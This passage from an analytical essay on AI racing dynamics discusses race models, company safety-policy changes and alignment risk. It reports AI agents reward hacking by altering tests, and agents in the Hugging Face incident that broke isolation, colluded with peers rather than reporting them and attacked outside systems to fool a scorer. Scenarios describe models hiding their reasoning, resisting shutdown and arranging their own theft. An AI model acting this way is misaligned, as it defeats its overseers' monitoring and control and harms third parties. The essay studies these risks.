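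The disagreement arises from different assumptions about how much danger a developer adds by going faster. In Polborn's model, a developer that moves faster than its rivals raises the risk by the full amount, however many rivals it has. In Gan's main version, total hazard at a given pace stays fixed as laboratories join, so each one causes a smaller part of it and has less reason to hold back. When Gan instead gives every laboratory its own fixed hazard, the competitive pressure to go faster peaks at three laboratories and then weakens. Total risk still rises as laboratories join in every case tried, up to five laboratories, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

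Real AI development probably has some of both features. One badly controlled system could be enough for a catastrophe, as Polborn assumes, but five companies training AI systems also create more chances of producing one. The case for merging a few large companies into fewer is weaker than the early models suggest. Merging them all into one developer removes the race in both Polborn's and Gan's models, but neither model covers what that developer might do with its power.

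### How people behave in a race

These results all describe what calculating players would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people did when they played a similar game for money. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, and whoever had gone furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2.

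Every unsafe move raised the winner's chance of a "setback" that wiped out their earnings from the game. For a player who always chose unsafe, that chance reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe would have earned 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe could each have expected 61 units in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So in the two riskier groups, both players would have been much better off if both had always chosen safe.

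The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. They chose unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group, which was added later, and 56% of the time in each of the others. The researchers had preregistered predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction.

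The more interesting results are less reliable because the researchers looked for these patterns afterwards. The strongest predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just played unsafe, the log-odds of an unsafe move rose by 0.607, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This estimate applies to a player whose own last move was safe and whose position in the race was average.

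The evidence for the effect in the title is much weaker. Each step a player was ahead lowered the log-odds of an unsafe move by 0.296, enough to reduce a 50% chance to 43%, but only when both players had just played safe. The *p*-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Among players whose own last move was unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment is decent evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them take more risks.

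The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the worry about AI is largely that others would be hurt too.

### How much the models' assumptions matter

All the models assume that arriving first is very valuable, and the danger shrinks quickly as that value falls. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and making it twice as decisive raises it to 81%. In the two-team example, the leader could take full precautions if enmity were 0.2 instead of 0.5. The value of arriving first could be smaller than companies think, because customers can switch when a rival releases a better model. But it could be larger if recursive self-improvement turns a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

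Companies' and governments' beliefs about the prize matter more than its true size. The usual case for racing treats states as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that states may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If both sides would rather slow down together than win a dangerous race, each needs only enough confidence that the other will slow down too. That trust is still hard to build, but better information can help.

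Gan's fixed 5% for safety research is a more doubtful assumption, since regulators and companies can change it. Raising every laboratory's share to 25% lowers the racing risk from 75% to 54%. The risk doesn't fall further because the laboratories respond by spending as much of their computing power as they can, 75%, on capability research. The same safety share under a common rule would lower the risk to 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race. The accord could still make the race safer. Finding out whether competition has in fact led companies to neglect safety requires evidence of their conduct, not a model.

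Real people are also less calculating than the players in the models. In a simplified version of the experiment's game, Fernández Domingos and Han find that rational players should play unsafe throughout when the maximum risk is 60%. When it is 90%, they should start safe and then copy their opponent, so two rational players would never make an unsafe move. Actual participants chose unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, which is more careful than the theory predicts at 60% and far more reckless at 90%. Companies have more time and better advice than people playing for £2, but it would be rash to trust any model's exact equilibrium.

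A few cautious leaders would not necessarily help. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer sets the level of risk, and the others match it because holding back would lose them the contest without making anyone safer. Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who heard in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk, but he later agreed to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy" because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model.

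The laboratories in Gan's model also choose one pace at the start and never react to each other, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and respond. In Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's 2026 model of mutual restraint, a high enough risk of disaster rules out endless racing.

Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that fear of a shared catastrophe is not enough to deter competitors from racing. Because the catastrophe would hit every competitor, it lowers the payoff from waiting as much as the payoff from going first, and so does not affect the decision about when to deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another version of the paper, concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter racing at all. That holds if the disaster is equally likely whether or not a given company holds back, but not in general. In Gan's model, a company's own haste adds to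 the danger, so a greater hazard gives it a reason to slow down, though not a strong enough one.

A loss that falls only on the company responsible does not cancel out in this way, and Tan finds that a large enough private liability makes waiting worthwhile again. In the two-team example, suppose the team that causes a disaster also incurs a penalty worth half as much as a successful project. The follower now has more to lose by taking risks, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8 without losing its place, and the probability of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. Lawsuits, lost customers and criminal charges could all serve as the penalty. The basic models leave these out, so they overstate the risk of accidents that a company would survive.

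## Has competition weakened safety work inside AI companies?

AI companies themselves say that competition has weakened their safety promises. There is less evidence that it has weakened the safety work itself. Insiders describe rushed releases, but they can seldom prove that a rival caused the rush.

| When | What changed | Reason the company gave | Was rivalry the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a risky system | A rival's release could change the overall danger | Yes, by the terms of the clause |
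| 2023 to 2025 | OpenAI reportedly gave testers much less time | Models improve more often, and automated tests can keep up | Probably in part |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stopped requiring protection against some insiders | Those insiders add little risk | Not according to Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe | Yes, along with other reasons |
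| Months before July 2026 | OpenAI added no safeguards after two employees warned about monitoring | Models had to come out on time | Plausible but unproven |

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which of its models need extra safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a new provision under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and publicly admit that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

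Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but there is a sensible argument for it. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's chatbot, refusing to give them in ChatGPT protects few people. This argument works for misuse, since a criminal needs only one careless supplier, but it is weaker for accidents because a second badly controlled system can fail even if the first does not.

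In Polborn's model, companies lower their safety standards to the level of the most reckless developer. OpenAI promised not to go that far, but its own leaders would decide whether it had met the conditions.

The clause did not remove any safeguard by itself, but another change that day had a more immediate effect. OpenAI stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models are, although recent ones had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI attributed this to new criteria for which dangers the framework should track, not to competition, and said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning.

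### Shorter testing

The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading 2023 model. The Financial Times had reported that testers who once had months now had days, and linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors.

In its announcement, OpenAI gave a different reason for changing how it tests models. It said advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. It said experts would still do slower "deep dives".

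Companies can do as much testing in less time if they automate it, since an automated suite can put more questions to a model overnight than a team of people could in a month. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and a person may need weeks to find a new one. The faster schedule is partly the companies' choice. A company with no rivals could save up several improvements and test them together, but a competing company may lose customers while it waits. So competition probably shortened testing, although the reports do not show how much danger longer testing would have revealed.

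### Anthropic's abandoned pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable, for example if a model became able to help make biological weapons. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

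Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The new policy distinguishes between measures the company plans to take regardless of its rivals and stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to following the stronger measures alone.

The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

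This is the clearest admission by any developer that rivalry changed a safety commitment. Anthropic weakened the promise in anticipation, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The leader in Armstrong's two-team model also cuts its precautions before the follower has overtaken it.

In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Government had been slow to act. The highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic quoted.

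These difficulties are real, but most of them would matter less without rivals. A company alone at the frontier could wait for a laboratory trial to finish or for security to improve. A company with competitors risked falling behind if it waited, so I think competition is mostly to blame for the end of this promise.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

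- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor at that level is careful.** If Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs, it will delay until it catches up.

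Neither covers a close rival with weak precautions, the case where competition is strongest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision since February, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

An earlier change had no stated connection with rivals. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its third level of security, ASL-3, did not need to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month. The reasoning may be right, but the timing shows how easily a company can narrow a standard it wrote itself just before having to meet it.

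### Warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They sent the emails months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The account appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

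The messages, which the Times saw, are good evidence that the employees gave a warning and that executives cared about the schedule. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' word. The exchange also doesn't show why the schedule mattered. Executives might have feared a rival's release, but a promise to customers or a wish to impress investors could also explain their answer.

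*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, includes two outside opinions and OpenAI's reply. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, thought OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its own systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, blamed poor controls and sloppy training, and said other AI companies were not much better. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and had slowed some development, but acknowledged it needed to improve faster.

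Days later, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major releases, resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He mainly objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, which he wrote "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). He wanted AI laboratories to copy aviation and nuclear power, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

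Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 releases, so he was in a good position to judge. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), he described a company that jumped from one launch to the next without enough control. Competition could explain this, but so could the company's own preference for moving fast. The same report mentions a researcher leaving Anthropic who directly accused the company and its rivals of putting the contest for technical leadership ahead of safety.

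### Signs that safety work has grown

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made safety changes that delayed training and used more computing power. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework and gave more computing power to research on how its models reason. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

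OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern, the attack and evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model in the framework's "Critical" category, making it the first model the company had classified that way. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That classification requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so OpenAI applied a rule that slowed its work.

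OpenAI says the pause hurts its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If so, competition discouraged the safety work but did not prevent it. This evidence is weaker because most of the changes came after a public failure. They show that OpenAI can be much more cautious than it had been, and people outside the company might reasonably ask why it waited.

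Companies also publish more than they used to. In September, OpenAI disclosed six new cases of worrying behaviour by its models under a framework for reporting misalignment (The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’*, 2026). California's lawsuit alleges that the company left out many other incidents. Anthropic's new policy requires a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, review by independent experts. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators are a better check than a published report because they can look for problems that the company did not choose to mention.

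Growth in safety teams is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the company may be growing faster. If a company doubles its safety staff and triples its other staff, the ratio of safety staff to other staff falls by a third. The models in the previous section depend on that ratio and on how much time the safety staff have, rather than on the number of people hired.

### The race to the top

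Competition could also improve safety. In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top," a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy it to win recruits and customers.

His example comes from hiring. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He wrote that other companies almost always become much more interested in X once a few candidates have done this. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, and managers notice when they lose several for the same reason. But the account comes from the chief executive whose strategy it defends, and he does not name any practice that spread this way.

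There is better evidence that safety policies spread between companies. Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, and that these voluntary frameworks helped shape the laws in California, New York and Europe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly confirms this, since it draws on the idea of responsible scaling policies. But it credits METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, with introducing them, and OpenAI wrote it to meet state and European law. METR and legislators therefore deserve some of the credit that Anthropic gives to competition.

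Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that by building ever stronger models to stay influential, Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of what recruits value.

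Amodei accepts much of the first point. He admits that leading the field speeds up AI development, and that a company that isn't in the lead can still influence others, though less. His case therefore depends on how much influence Anthropic gains by being first, and whether that is worth the extra speed. He cites Anthropic's record, including times when it gave up revenue or part of its lead. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't.

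The race to the top probably works best for safety practices that outsiders can see and that take little money or time. A recruit can read a company's safety framework before accepting a job, but can't easily check whether the company monitors its models properly during an internal test. Even under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay a model. Companies can therefore copy one another's safety documents while all neglecting slower, less visible work.

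### Scorecards and expert opinion

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades AI developers on areas such as risk assessment and governance. The experts use public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

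The index is useful for comparing companies, but it rewards disclosure, so it can underrate a company that does good work privately and may overrate one whose conduct falls short of its published plans. The institute also campaigns for much slower development and organised a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. The outside panel reduces the risk of bias, but the institute still chooses what the panel grades. Even a fair low grade cannot show that competition caused it.

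In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). One was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The study ran over three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

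Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score on the list. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is much easier to reach, so the 16.6% figure is not an estimate of the chance of mass death.

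The experts also considered a future with practical safety measures, in which five risks, including dangerous capabilities and concentrated power, stayed above 10%. Competition was not among those five, although every risk stayed above 5%. So the panel thought competition was among the worst dangers without those measures, but more manageable than some others.

The study measures informed opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages are not real-world frequencies. The categories also overlap, so a race that led to the careless release of a model able to design weapons could count under competition, dangerous capabilities or weapons. The study is good evidence that many specialists take the mechanism seriously, but it doesn't show how often competition has changed a company's decisions.

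### Competition or bad management?

The best remedy for weak safety work depends on its cause. A rule that applies to every company helps if good managers are cutting corners to keep up with rivals. If the managers are the problem, replacing them or making the company pay for its mistakes would help more.

The two causes should produce different patterns. Pressure from competition should rise when a rival is close to a release and ease when a company has a comfortable lead. Bad management should affect some companies much more than others facing the same rivals. Inexperience should fade as people learn, and an inexperienced manager should usually respond to a clear warning.

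OpenAI's problems seem to have more than one cause. Independent researchers told the Times they had found flaws exposing employees' messages and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that the company at first ignored them. Answering those researchers would hardly have delayed a model, so carelessness explains this better than competition does. Inexperience doesn't explain the ignored emails well, because the employees had told the executives what was wrong.

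A New Yorker investigation puts more of the blame on leadership. According to Tech Brew's summary, it alleges that Sam Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had championed in public. The investigation drew on internal documents, but these included notes by Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor.

Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, have disclosed that models escaped their tests and attacked other systems, which makes it harder to blame all the incidents on one company's managers. But all four companies work with a new technology that nobody fully understands, so shared inexperience could explain the similarity as easily as competition could. OpenAI reported the most incidents of worrying behaviour, which suggests either that its management made things worse or that it was more open about such incidents.

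The August reforms suggest that competition doesn't fully explain weak safety work. OpenAI faced much the same rivals before and after the attack, yet it found the computing power for far more monitoring afterward. The expected harm to the company from another failure, including lawsuits and lost trust, had risen. This fits the earlier result that a company is more careful when it bears the penalty for its own failures. Competition and management can also act together, since rivals create time pressure and managers decide whether to save time on safety or on something else.

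The companies' internal release records would provide better evidence. For each release, an investigator would need the planned and actual testing time, the problems still open at launch, and the reason for every change of date. Competition would be the likely cause if companies cut testing mainly when a rival was about to release a model, whereas cuts that were just as common at other times would point to management. California's case against OpenAI could bring some of these records to light, because each side in a civil lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other.

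## Does racing make a misaligned general AI more likely?

Racing probably makes misalignment more likely, but nobody has measured by how much. Unwanted goals come from the way companies train AI, and a company with no rivals would train it in much the same way. A race mainly takes away time to notice and correct a bad goal before the system is powerful enough to do great harm.

### How training can produce a goal nobody chose

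Developers train modern AI models instead of writing goals into them. They first train a model to predict text, then give it a very large number of tasks and score its attempts automatically. When an attempt scores well, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that similar attempts become more likely. Researchers call this second stage reinforcement learning.

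The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Suppose a company wants a model that repairs faulty programs, and rewards it whenever the program passes a set of tests. The model could earn the same reward by repairing the program or by altering the tests, so training strengthens both behaviors. Altering the tests is an example of reward hacking, which is common in current models. METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's summary of its findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

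A model can also learn the wrong goal from an accurate score. In a 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a simple video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI ran past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which goal the AI had learned.

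That mistake is harmless in a game, but it would matter more in a system that can plan for weeks, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no interference. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that this danger requires neither consciousness nor hostility. They also write that for a misaligned system to cause extinction, the harm would have to spread widely, attempts to stop it would have to fail, and scattered populations would have to be unable to adapt or recover. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next, and most of what researchers have observed so far concerns the start of this sequence.

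### Four ways haste could add to the risk

Racing leaves less time for alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. Suppose researchers need two years to learn how to align an AI that is better than they are at research. They will be ready if a slower pace produces that AI in three years, but not if a race produces it in one. If they needed only six months, they would be ready at either pace, and if they needed 20 years, they would not be ready at either. Speed matters most when the difficulty of alignment falls between these extremes, and much of the disagreement about racing is about whether it does.

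Amodei thinks racing makes a misaligned general AI more likely. He expects that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, extra time for alignment work would help most once models are already capable, which is also when a lead over rivals is most valuable.

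Haste can also weaken testing. A bad goal is visible only in situations where it leads to different behaviour from the intended one, and testers need time to think of those situations. Even when they test the right situation, they can miss a rare failure. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, compared with 5% for a test of 30,000 runs. Automation makes the larger test practical, but it helps little with failures that nobody has thought of.

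A third danger is that a company hands its research over to AI systems before it knows whether it can trust them. A laboratory that is a month behind its rivals has a strong reason to let its models design experiments and train their successors. If those models have unintended goals, they may pass those goals on, or do poor safety work that people cannot easily tell from good work.

Even AI systems that do research honestly could advance capabilities faster than safety, because capability is easier to measure. Developers can test whether a program runs faster, but a proposed way to align a future system may look convincing and be wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR recently asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task that depends on judgement, and that its staff found none of the results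 useful. If models stay better at coding than at judgement, handing research over to them will speed up capabilities more than safety. A developer with no rivals could wait for their judgement to improve before doing so.

Finally, a company may be reluctant to withdraw a flawed model while its rivals advance. Withdrawal costs revenue, and it also slows the company's research if the model does much of that work. A firm with a one-month lead would lose it by shelving its best model for a month. Retraining the model is quicker, but may only teach it to hide the fault. This reluctance has limits, since OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack.

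### How fast capability is growing

All four dangers are worse when each new level of capability arrives sooner. METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

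A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If a company spends three months testing a model, the frontier time horizon will have grown by almost 80% when it finishes. The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

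AI is doing more of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

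Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff also examined Anthropic from the inside. They concluded that its capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

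Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may slow the race a little by keeping useful findings from rivals, but they also keep the best evidence about the danger from the public and lawmakers. Without competitors, Anthropic would have had much less reason to redact it.

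There is good evidence that the benchmarks overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of task that models could complete with 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible, which would exaggerate the gap, and Anthropic's models might do better. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two strongest, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

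So AI that can run a laboratory alone may be further off than the steepest charts of AI progress suggest. That would give alignment researchers more time, whether or not developers are racing. But being unreliable doesn't make existing agents safe, because an agent that is bad at finishing projects can still do damage along the way.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked at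 OpenAI for six days.

The agents that began the cheating had mostly been given impossible tasks by accident. They could not succeed honestly, so they looked for a way to make the automated scorer record a success. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked, and stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. This was reward hacking by many agents, of the kind that training can be expected to produce.

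Many agents had no personal stake in the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and they tended to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of the 533 agents active while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly took part. Their willingness to join is more worrying than the cheating, because a safety plan that relies on one copy of a model to report another would fail if the copies side with each other.

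The investigators found little sign that the agents were plotting against people. In a shorter post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) noted that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and that their attempts to mislead targeted the scorer. Nothing in the findings suggests that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take control of a large part of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

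### Would a slower company have had the same accident?

A slower company would probably have trained agents with the same tendency to cheat. It would also have used reinforcement learning, and it would have wanted persistent agents because customers want an assistant that does not give up. The main model in the attack was an unreleased one that the investigators call "highly persistent". Google, Meta and Anthropic have had similar incidents, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. But racing could still be a cause, because all these companies are in the race and no developer has built equally capable agents at a slower pace.

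The scale of the attack is easier to blame on haste. According to OpenAI's own presentation at the Black Hat security conference, which Greenblatt mentions, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Better monitoring might have caught this in the two months that followed, but when two employees raised warnings about monitoring, executives cited the release schedule. Checking that every task was possible would also have removed the usual trigger.

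The investigation can't settle the matter, because OpenAI's agreement with the researchers covered only the agents' behaviour, not its safeguards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for a fuller inquiry, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months. If ordinary training runs caused the behaviour, a slower company would have had the same problem, but the race is a better explanation if OpenAI skipped checks it would otherwise have made.

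A slower company that suffered the same attack would have had longer to respond. Warnings arrive when models reach a certain level of capability, but people need months to investigate, repair the training and agree on new safeguards. At the rate METR measured, time horizons more than doubled between the attack in July and the end of November. A company in a race has to learn from one generation of agents while it is already training the next.

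### Scenarios of a race

The AI Futures Project has written detailed scenarios of how a race might end. They are forecasts written as stories, and the authors chose the events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain that finds evidence that its best model is misaligned while a Chinese rival is close behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using the model, and the model's successors eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds a safer one. The year in the title was the one the authors thought most likely, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

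The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, who are only a month behind. It also assumes that the misaligned model, Agent-4, resists being shut down.

Competition does harm early in this story. OpenBrain lets its model reason in a compressed form that people cannot read, because it is more efficient, and NeuroMorph copies it. Elaris keeps to readable text, which makes cheating easier to catch, and falls behind. NeuroMorph then releases an agent that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The company withdraws the agent immediately and raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 4% to 9%. But with OpenBrain's lead growing, NeuroMorph uses its next model internally even though it cannot rule out that the model has merely become better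 at hiding its faults.

Later, competition helps. The government has the Elaris model examine Agent-4 for signs of misalignment, which would be harder if there were only one advanced AI. It then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. A company is reluctant to withdraw its best system, but the government has less to lose because it still has the Elaris model. However, Agent-4 has foreseen this and already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and China takes the lead.

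The story makes a good case that rivals can be both a danger and a safeguard, but it can't show how often they are either. The authors also assumed that alignment was slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*, so the number of companies isn't the only possible reason events unfold differently.

The group's predictions about progress have been too fast so far, but not wildly wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They raised that to about 75% in July. Their forecasts have moved a lot as well:

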